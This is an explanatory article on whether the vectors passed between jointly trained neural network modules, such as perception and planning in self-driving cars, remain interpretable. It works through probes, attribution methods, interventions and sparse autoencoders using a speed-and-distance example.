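# Do the learned representations passed between jointly trained neural networks stay interpretable to humans?

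## What passes between two networks trained together

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does something useful. Large systems usually consist of several networks, or several distinct parts of one network, and engineers call each part a module. One module, the sender, turns its input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The next module, the receiver, takes that vector as input. The vector is the interface between them. Engineers can specify in advance what each number in the vector means. They can also leave the meaning open and train both modules together on the final task, but then it is uncertain whether anyone will understand what the sender passes on.

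In a self-driving car, for example, a perception network turns camera images into a vector, and a planner turns that vector into a path or a braking command. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is, such as how far the planned path lies from the one a human driver took in the same situation. Backpropagation works backwards from the output through the planner, across the interface and through the perception network, calculating how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight is then adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called joint training, or end-to-end training, because the planner's error is used to adjust the perception network as well.

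Backpropagation returns only one derivative to the perception network for each number in the vector, and these derivatives don't refer to speed, distance or any other human idea. Suppose the vector holds the numbers 10 and 30, and the planner multiplies them by −2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 10. If the right answer was 4 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 36. The derivatives at the interface are −24 and 12, so a larger first number and a smaller second number would reduce the loss. Training then adjusts the perception network's weights to move the two numbers in those directions.

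### Formats fixed in advance and formats left to training

A predefined interface is one whose format and meaning people choose before training. In driving, it usually consists of bounding boxes. The modular systems described in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reduce moving objects to three-dimensional boxes, which an engineer can inspect to see what information the planner received. Any information that doesn't fit the format is lost, so the planner can respond to a ball only if the perception engineers have included "ball" in the list of detectable objects.

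In a learned interface, training determines the format and meaning of what one network passes to another. *MOJITO* (2026), which proposes a new driving model, says that most existing end-to-end driving systems extract a compact map of learned features and pass it to a separate planning module. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a driving system whose modules exchange "queries", learned vectors that each represent something like a nearby vehicle or a lane. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned vectors but which also outputs objects and road elements for safety checks.

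People can mean different things when they ask whether an interface is interpretable. An interface is readable if a person can understand it without a trained tool, as with an entry such as "car, 30 metres ahead". A property such as distance is decodable if a tool can recover it from the vector, whether or not a person could. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict the property from the numbers. A property is used if it affects the receiver's output. For example, a perception network might pass on the colour of the car ahead to a planner whose weights cancel it out. A probe would then find the colour even though it made no difference to the driving. To test whether the receiver uses a property, researchers have to change the vector and observe the effect on the output, which they call an intervention.

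### Why the task does not fix the code

Write h for the sender and g for the receiver, so that the whole system computes g(h(x)) for an input x. Now take any invertible map A, that is, any transformation which a second one, A⁻¹, undoes exactly. Replace the sender by A∘h (first h, then A) and the receiver by g∘A⁻¹. The new pair computes

(g∘A⁻¹) ∘ (A∘h) = g∘h.

The altered system passes A(h(x)) between the networks instead of h(x), but its output is the same for every possible input. A loss that measures only the final output is therefore the same for both versions.

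Let the two numbers from before be a speed of 10 metres per second and a distance of 30 metres to the car ahead. With weights −2 and 1 the planner computes −2·speed + distance = 10, the metres to spare beyond a two-second gap. A different sender might pass

u1 = 2·speed + distance = 50
u2 = speed + distance = 40.

A planner with weights −3 and 4 then computes −150 + 160 = 10. The agreement holds for every speed and distance, because −3·(2·speed + distance) + 4·(speed + distance) simplifies to −2·speed + distance. A car with this pair of modules would therefore brake at the same moments as a car with the original pair. But the 50 and the 40 are each a mixture of speed and distance, and a person watching the two numbers change during a drive would struggle to say what either meant.

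Both quantities can still be recovered exactly, since the speed is u1 − u2 and the distance is 2u2 − u1. The code is therefore perfectly decodable but unreadable. It also contains information the planner doesn't use. If the speed rises by 1 and the distance by 2, the planner's output stays at 10 under either code, although a probe would detect the change.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a simple jointly trained pair. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses data into a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the data from it. If both are linear (they only multiply by weights and add), training finds the space spanned by the directions along which the data vary most, but not the individual directions. This is because the encoder's output can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without affecting the reconstruction,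 as long as the decoder applies the inverse. If the encoder passes 256 numbers to the decoder, this matrix has 65,536 entries that can vary. The same freedom exists between the layers of deeper linear networks (*Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, 2026).

The argument shows that the task does not determine which code the networks use. But gradient descent from a given starting point may reach some codes far more easily than others with the same loss, so the argument does not show that training picks one at random.

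### What narrows the choice

The two modules can only use a code that one can learn to produce and the other can learn to decode. If the interface has linear layers on both sides, they can absorb an invertible matrix applied to the representation, so it does not raise the loss. But a small planner could not undo an elaborate nonlinear transformation, so the loss would stay high.

Weight penalties narrow things further. Engineers often add to the loss a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, known as L2 regularization. Suppose the sender's last layer starts from speed and distance. Passing them on unchanged costs 2, the planner's weights cost 5, and the total is 7. The mixed code (50, 40) costs 7 in the sender and 25 in the planner, 32 in all, so the penalty counts heavily against it. Now rotate the code instead of stretching it:

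v1 = 0.6·speed + 0.8·distance = 30
v2 = −0.8·speed + 0.6·distance = 10.

With weights −0.4 and 2.2 the planner again gets 10, and the total penalty is again exactly 7. The coordinates are as mixed as before, and the penalty is no higher than with the plain ones. Kunin and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear autoencoders, L2 penalties narrow the possible changes of coordinates from all invertible maps to rotations and reflections. An earlier paper had reported recovering the principal directions of the data from a trained linear autoencoder, which should have been impossible. When Kunin and colleagues looked at the training code, they found an L2 penalty. The recovery takes a standard matrix calculation on the decoder's weights. The coordinates of the encoded vector remain rotated, so the penalty makes the vector easier to decode but does little for a person reading it.

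Unequal penalties on different coordinates can also fix the axes, but learning the rotation then tends to be slow. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proposes a modified update rule to address this. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) explains that penalizing absolute values instead of squares rules out free rotation but still allows coordinates to trade places. Someone would therefore still have to find out which coordinate represented the speed.

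Most networks also apply a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and a common one replaces negative numbers with zero. At a speed of 30 metres per second and a distance of 30 metres, v2 is −6, so the function would change it to zero. Speed and distance themselves are never negative, so it would leave them unchanged. Such functions treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions, which is some reason to hope that single coordinates will mean something.

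Requiring the sender to pick one symbol from a fixed set rules out continuous mixing but not relabelling. Ten symbols can be paired one-to-one with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, and two networks that learn the code together can do equally well with any of them.

Engineers can also freeze one network's weights so that it cannot adjust to changes in the other. A planner with weights frozen at −2 and 1 would turn (50, 40) into −60, so the sender would need a different code. It could still send (11, 32), or any other pair that the planner turns into 10.

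Direct supervision constrains the representation most. The engineer adds a loss term that penalizes the gap between, say, the first number passed and the measured speed. The effect depends heavily on where the term applies. Hu and colleagues supervise the tracked objects and map elements that UniAD's modules derive from their queries, but the modules pass on the queries themselves. This kind of training pushes the vectors passed between modules to encode the objects in decodable form, but doesn't make them any easier to read directly.

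### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Researchers in a related area hoped to learn meaningful coordinates without labels. A representation is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position, affects only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary data from the observations alone.

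Their theorem shows that for any two or more statistically independent factors, infinitely many invertible maps mix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. For example, two independent bell-curve variables can form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, though the theorem also covers distributions that rotation would visibly change. A world generated from the old factors therefore produces the same data as a world generated from the new ones. A code that is disentangled for one world is entangled for the other, and a learner that has only the data cannot determine which world produced them. The follow-up *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinitely many samples would not help.

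The proof assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. It also assumes that the method has no labels and no inductive bias, meaning no built-in preference for solutions that happen to fit the structure of the data. Real data may well have such structure, so disentanglement could still succeed in practice. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, the random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

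A jointly trained interface is somewhat different because the task supplies labels, but those labels are for the receiver's output. If the right output depends on speed and distance only through −2·speed + distance, no number of labels can determine which coordinate of the interface should hold the speed.

### Form, information and division of work

So far, only the form of the code has varied. Joint training can also change what information the code contains and how the modules divide the work. A tool that handles changes in form may be useless for these other changes.

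Joint training can remove information from what the sender passes. The planner needs only −2·speed + distance, so the sender could compute that itself and pass the single number 10. No probe can recover the distance from this number, since a speed of 20 and a distance of 50 also give 10. L2 regularization even encourages this, because a sender that passes only the combination, suitably scaled, lowers the total penalty to about 4.5, compared with 7 for the plain code. In the autoencoders that Kunin and colleagues analyse, the code loses any direction along which the data vary too little relative to the strength of the penalty, however much data there is. Joint training can also add information, such as the ball that the box format had no slot for.

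Joint training can shift work from one network to the other without removing any information from what passes between them. For example, a perception network might pass speed, distance and the finished margin, (10, 30, 10), to a planner that copies the third number. A probe would correctly find the distance in the second coordinate, but it would be wrong to infer that the planner calculates with the distance, because the perception network has already done the planning. According to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021), end-to-end training makes it impossible to separate cleanly the parts that extract features from the parts that control the car. Glasmachers (2017) argues in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that a network's layout suggests the role its designer intended for each module, but nothing in the training enforces that role.

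### Two expectations

Driving companies' warnings about opaque systems are not evidence that researchers have tried to decode a learned interface and failed, though the discussion above makes it natural to expect a code that only the two networks can read. The warnings are about designs with no intermediate output that engineers can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns of "black box failures" in systems that go straight from pixels to steering. GM's *Compound AI* contrasts such systems with modular designs, whose intermediate representations engineers can interpret.

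The online essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues nearly the opposite. It gives the example of a customer who orders sculptures from an artist, who in turn asks for materials. For the trade to work, each message must specify one action, and the same action every time. If there are too many possible sculptures for each to have its own number, the messages will consist of parts (how many figures, what expression on each face), and every part must keep its meaning from order to order. Repeated exchanges thus produce a data format. If a trained network contains specialised modules, the essay argues, they too must exchange messages in consistent formats. Deciphering one of these formats would be like learning an unfamiliar programming language, which is laborious once but then helps with every program written in it, whereas a random tangle of machine code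 has to be deciphered afresh each time. Interfaces would then be the best place to start interpreting a network, and a good place to edit one, since changing a channel built for communication should have predictable effects.

Another essay, *Toward Statistical Mechanics of Interfaces Under Selection*, gives a reason from electronics to expect tidy signals. A buffer takes in a sloppy voltage for 0 or 1 and puts out a cleaner one, and large circuits need components like this to be robust.

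One reader of the essay on internal interfaces, who had spent five years with the MySQL source code, expected long optimization to produce working software with no clear module boundaries, and cited a central function of more than 1,500 lines. Someone replied that comments in the function divide it into five phases, so programmers evidently do find parts in it. In a separate comment, a reader objected that people can follow a description only if it uses human concepts, and that nobody has yet shown that the narrow channels between modules carry them.

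The two expectations are more compatible than they look. In the speed and distance example, the mixed code is consistent: u1 equals 2·speed + distance in every frame of every drive, so anyone who works out the format once can decode all later traffic between those two modules. A second pair, trained from different starting weights, might have learned other mixtures. Consistency therefore helps with decoding but doesn't help a person read the raw numbers. The essay offers no experiments either. Its inference from regular traffic to messages made of separable parts is also weaker for networks than for customers, because training may put little pressure on a module that can send hundreds of finely graded numbers at once to keep the parts separate.

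### Why engineers train modules jointly, and how it can fail

Separately trained modules can each do well on objectives that don't serve the final goal. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes perception modules that optimize detection scores only weakly related to planning, and planners that work from abstractions that leave out some of the sensor data. Joint training optimizes every step for the final goal. Waymo also found that a collection of small specialised modules becomes unmaintainable at scale. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in a talk covered in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that his team had liked the explicit modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but gave it up because writing human values into code proved so hard.

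Hu and colleagues measured part of the benefit by comparing UniAD with a version in which the same tasks share one feature extractor but do not feed one another. Linking the modules through learned queries cut the average collision rate of the planned paths from 0.94 to 0.43 percent on nuScenes, a standard driving data set. A planner trained with no intermediate tasks had a rate of 0.77 percent, so supervising the intermediate tasks improved the driving as well as making the system easier to inspect. None of these variants passed boxes, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from letting training determine the format. Guan and colleagues caution more generally that tests against recorded drives often fail to measure what matters on the road, including how a system recovers from its own mistakes.

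Joint training can also fail. Glasmachers built a tiny module with 94 weights that receives one of ten symbols, compresses it into four numbers and restores it. One module learns this easily. When he chained several and trained them together, the computation needed grew roughly tenfold with each added module, and with five in the chain, eight of ten runs still hadn't succeeded after a billion gradient computations. He then stacked the same modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3 percent accuracy on its own. With two modules on top, only three of ten runs learned to tell all the digits apart, and with four, none did. He argues that until at least one module is reasonably trained, none of them receives a meaningful direction for improvement.

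In his last experiment, a simulated robot had to commit to five moves in advance. One module, the predictor, predicted what each move would lead to, and another, the chooser, used those predictions to select the moves. Good choices depended on accurate predictions, which the predictor could learn only if the chosen moves explored enough of the board. Trained together, the modules succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoids penalties. Each module learned easily on its own, and training the predictor first on random moves and then the chooser solved the problem.

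Glasmachers calls his examples somewhat contrived, and engineers have since trained far larger systems jointly, though not always from scratch. Hu and colleagues first trained UniAD's tracking and mapping modules for six epochs (passes through the data), then trained the whole system together for another twenty, because they found this two-stage procedure more stable.

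## How probes, feature attribution and interventions read an interface

Suppose joint training has succeeded and the car's perception network passes the planner the mixed code u1 = 2·speed + distance and u2 = speed + distance. At 10 metres per second and 30 metres from the car ahead, an engineer who doesn't know these formulas sees only the numbers 50 and 40. To interpret them, she can train a probe, intervene, or use feature attribution, which divides the planner's output between u1 and u2.

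### Training a probe

To train a speed probe, the engineer freezes both networks, runs them on recorded drives and stores each vector with the measured speed. She sets some pairs aside for testing and fits a small model to the rest. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. On the mixed code, training would find the weights 1 and −1 for speed and −1 and 2 for distance, which return exactly 10 and 30. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them to predict what pictures showed from the internal vectors of two image recognition networks.

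A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a language model had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For one model set to reason at length, a linear probe reached 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. In the paper's other comparisons, the neural network did about as well as the linear probe, so a linear probe's failure is often some evidence that the information is missing, but only weak evidence.

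### Control tasks

A flexible probe can be accurate and still show very little about the code. If the interface contained the whole camera image, for example, a large enough probe could learn to estimate distances from pixels, which would make it a second perception network.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and probed the vectors for the word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize the tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

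| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as accurate on randomly assigned tags, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

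Speed and distance are continuous, so they need a different score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values among the examples, trains the probe on the shuffled data ten times, and reports

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets ÷ average error on the shuffled targets).

If a speed probe is off by 2 metres per second on average and its shuffled counterpart by 8, the reduction is 0.75.

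*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. If a vector identifies the word and each word has a fixed random tag, the vector determines the tag. Low selectivity can therefore reflect how easy it is to identify the word, as well as how much the probe can memorize.

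The method remains standard, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives Hewitt and Liang's formula. Researchers have also adapted the control to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Gaps are longer on motorways than in town, so an engineer testing a distance probe could similarly shuffle distances only among frames from the same road.

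### Probes that rely on a correlation

Testing a probe on frames from the same drives can't reveal that it has learned a relationship that holds only in those drives. Suppose every recorded driver stayed exactly three seconds behind the car ahead, so the distance in metres was always three times the speed in metres per second. Then u1 is always five times the speed, and a probe that returns u1 ÷ 5 gives the correct speed on every recorded frame. If a driver later stays 50 metres behind the car ahead at 10 metres per second, u1 is 70 and the probe returns 14 instead of 10.

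Evaluations show this happens often. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9 percent of their performance on texts from other collections, apparently because they had relied on cues such as topic and language. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for a language model's uncertainty worked well on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data, with one exception, none beat a baseline that needs no training labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes an earlier case in which probes meant to detect true statements failed when the statements contained a negation.

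Probes for some properties generalize better. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for grammaticality mostly carried over from one grammatical phenomenon to another. The share of successful probes fell by only 2 to 4 percent on average when tests on the training phenomenon were excluded, although the probes remained more accurate on that phenomenon. A probe's score on data like its training data therefore can't show whether it detects the property itself, so an engineer needs test drives in which the likely correlations don't hold.

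### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested a case where the receiver could not have needed it. Their networks turned two sentences into vectors and then decided whether the first sentence implied the second. In one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one network's vectors with 82.79 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 82.93 percent for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

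Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, which already encoded tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 63 percent, and it was again nearly the same whether or not the task could involve tense. Engineers who begin joint training with an already trained perception network can expect similar leftover information.

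The researchers also built an artificial task in which only the first letter of a string mattered, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. A probe detected the c with accuracy well above chance. Its accuracy fell as they made the vectors shorter, which suggests that a narrow interface carries less unused information than a wide one.

### Dividing the output among the coordinates

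A probe takes no account of the planner at all. Feature attribution starts from the planner's output and assigns each coordinate a share of it. A widely used method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user first chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The method then follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and calculates at each point how fast the output F changes with each coordinate. The share of coordinate i is

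IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A coordinate's share is its change multiplied by the average rate at which it affects the output along the path. The shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

The averaging matters when an output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the local slope assigns x no share in the output. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct share of 1.

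The car's planner is linear, so each slope is constant and each share is the weight times the change from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the original code gives −2·10 = −20 for speed and +30 for distance. The mixed code gives −3·50 = −150 for u1 and 4·40 = +160 for u2. Both pairs add up to 10, but the large opposing numbers in the second pair come from the choice of coordinates, so the engineer can't learn anything about driving from them. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a car at the same speed and two seconds behind (speed 10, distance 20), speed gets a share of 0 and distance gets +10.

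Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Both versions of the car compute the same function of the image, so their attributions to the camera pixels must match. At the interface, the relevant function is the planner alone, and the requirement does not apply because the two planners compute different functions of the numbers they receive. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claims that integrated gradients is unique, and characterise the method in other ways. One characterisation uses affine scale invariance, which means that converting a coordinate from metres to feet does not change the attributions, but this guarantee does not cover mixing two coordinates.

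*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied attribution to the internal layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, so it could credit a detector for floppy ears, where earlier work had credited pixels. Its method multiplies each internal number by the slope of the output with respect to that number, and it also works for combinations of numbers. The vector (50, 40) is the sum of 10·(2, 1), which comes from the speed, and 30·(1, 1), which comes from the distance. With slopes of −3 and 4, the speed part contributes −3·20 + 4·10 = −20 and the distance part −3·30 + 4·30 = 30. This recovers the sensible attributions, but only because someone already knew the two directions. The article cautions that no attribution method is clearly right.

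### Sanity checks and impossibility theorems

Researchers usually display attributions to pixels as a saliency map, an image that highlights the most important regions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced practically the same maps with random weights as with trained ones.

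With integrated gradients, a bird in the picture remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the map's rank correlation with the original, signs included, fell to zero almost at once. The formula multiplies the slopes by the input, so a strong input shows up in the map whatever the network does with it. The same problem can occur at an interface. If a planner had arbitrary weights of 2 and −1, coordinates of 50 and 40 would get shares of 100 and −40, and someone looking only at the size of those shares could mistake them for a finding.

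*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of these checks depends on the images. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection. If a planner's output depends only on the distance, and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the attribution at F(30) − F(0), regardless of the outputs at distances in between. One planner's output might rise steadily from 0 to 30, while another's might climb to 40 at a distance of 20 metres and then decline to 30. Both get an attribution of +30, even though an extra metre raises the first planner's output and lowers the second's.

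Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, meet both conditions. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models that respond in those different ways but receive the same attribution. In the worst case, a test based on the attribution is therefore no better than random guessing. The proof needs a class of models that can take many piecewise linear shapes, as neural networks can. It does not apply to linear models like the car's planner, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly.

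Worst cases might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard data sets and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

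They recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output instead. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90 percent of real dependencies without a false alarm.

Redundancy also limits feature attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally good models can rely on different ones, a ranking of all the features cannot be both faithful to each model and stable from one model to the next. A proof-checking program has verified the argument. A perception network that sends speed, distance and the margin creates this situation, because one planner can copy the margin while another recalculates it from speed and distance.

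### Changing one number or one concept

The simplest intervention is to edit a single coordinate. If the engineer raises u1 from 50 to 51, the planner's output falls from 10 to 7. The probes now return a speed of 11 and a distance of 29. Her edit changed both, so the drop in output doesn't show that u1 represents something like speed. To raise only the speed to 11, she has to add 2 to u1 and 1 to u2, which gives (52, 41) and an output of 8.

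If speed and distance vary independently, subtracting the average vector of slow frames from the average vector of fast ones gives the direction that changes only the speed. The distances cancel out, and the difference points along (2, 1). The probe's weights, (1, −1), are a poor guide to this direction because they detect speed by cancelling out the influence of distance. Adding them to the original vector gives (51, 39), which corresponds to a speed of 12 and a distance of 27, so the distance changes too.

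Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the same contrast in three language models. They built a series of directions from this difference of averages to one that corrects for the variation within each group, as a good probe does. They measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or positive sentiment, and how much adding it to the model's internal vector shifted the output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing the output was at least as close to the difference of averages as the best direction for detection was.

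Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another through a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of their advantage over chance. The directions for changing the output kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand.

Other recent work finds similar gaps between what probes detect and what interventions change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a true-or-false bit from a language model with a perfect score, yet small pushes along the probe's direction had no effect in two of the test conditions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe along one direction marked out a broad region of 16 layers, but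 interventions along that direction had their largest effect at a single layer. These results suggest that we can't reliably predict where an edit will work from where a probe works best.

### Deleting and swapping

Ablation means deleting something from the vector to see whether the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed a version of this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They train a linear probe for a property, delete the direction it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe can do better than always giving the most common answer. Then they pass the stripped vector to the rest of the network.

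They applied this to BERT, a language model, and measured how well it predicted words. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 94.12 to 12.31 percent. But this required deleting 585 directions, and deleting 585 random ones cut accuracy to 56.47 percent, so a good part of the drop came from deleting so many. A probe could detect phrase beginnings with 85.12 percent accuracy, against 59.25 percent for always giving the most common answer, yet after this information was removed, BERT scored 94.21 percent, slightly above the original 94.00. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have processed this information in an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.25 for removing random directions. Across the six properties they studied,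 they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

The mixed code shows why the random comparison is needed. Deleting the direction (1, −1) turns (50, 40) into (45, 45). The speed probe now returns 0, but the distance probe and the planner's output are both 45. Removing only the speed would have left both at 30. Both remaining numbers equal 1.5·speed + distance, so a new probe could still predict the speed to some extent, and a second round of deletion would remove the distance too.

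A swap test gives the planner the vector from a different frame. At a speed of 20 and a distance of 30, the vector is (70, 50) and the planner returns −10. If the engineer inserts this vector into the first frame, the output should move from 10 to −10. If it stays near 10, the planner must be getting its information elsewhere, perhaps from a separate speedometer input. The second frame must require a different output from the first. At a speed of 20 and a distance of 50, for example, the margin is again 10, so the swap would change nothing even if the planner relied entirely on the vector.

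Swapping the whole vector shows that the planner depends on it, but doesn't show which property the planner uses. Esser, Rombach and Ommer swap one concept at a time in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They leave the original network unchanged and train an invertible map that turns its internal vector into separate blocks, one for each concept and one for everything else. They train the map on pairs of images that share a single concept, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. To edit a vector, they translate it into blocks, replace one block with the same block from another image, and translate the result back. In the car, such a map would turn (50, 40) into (10, 30), where 10 is the speed. Changing the speed to 20 and translating back gives (70, 50), and the planner returns the correct −10.

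### Inputs the receiver has never seen

An intervention is hard to interpret if it produces a vector that never occurs in normal use. Suppose the engineer takes u2 from a frame where the car stands still 10 metres behind another and both coordinates are 10. The combined vector (50, 10) corresponds to a speed of 40 and a distance of −30. The linear planner returns −110, but a real neural network might return almost any value for a negative distance. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about altering pixels, since the score may drop simply because the network has never seen such an image.

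Swapping whole vectors avoids impossible combinations of values within a vector, but the new vector can still conflict with the planner's other inputs. Esser and colleagues found that gradual changes among their separate concepts produced meaningful images, while moving in a straight line between two original vectors produced ghostly overlays. Sadeghi and Becker limited every direction to the same average disturbance on unrelated sentences, so that none could score higher just by disrupting the model more. They caution that the disturbance may still differ on the task itself.

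### Sparse autoencoders when there are no labels

Probes can find only the properties that someone has thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder can find candidate properties without labels. Its encoder turns a vector h into a long list of numbers f1, f2 and so on, and its decoder rebuilds h as f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …, where each d is a learned direction. Each number is the activation of one unit, which researchers call a feature. The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps most of the numbers at or near zero. After training, people try to work out what each feature represents from the examples that activate it.

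A useful autoencoder for the mixed code would learn the directions (2, 1) and (1, 1) and give them the values 10 and 30 in the familiar frame. But the penalty favours fewer features, and a single feature with the direction (5, 4) and the value 10 would also rebuild (50, 40). Speed and distance are present in nearly every frame, so the method is poorly suited to them. It should work better for things that are usually absent, such as a pedestrian on the road.

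In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to examine a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were among the top 16 in both rankings. Deleting features that ranked highly in both changed 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and deleting random ones changed 1 percent. The gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 percent when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The autoencoder's reconstruction had a normalized squared error of 0.21, so the model may be using information that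 none of the features captures.

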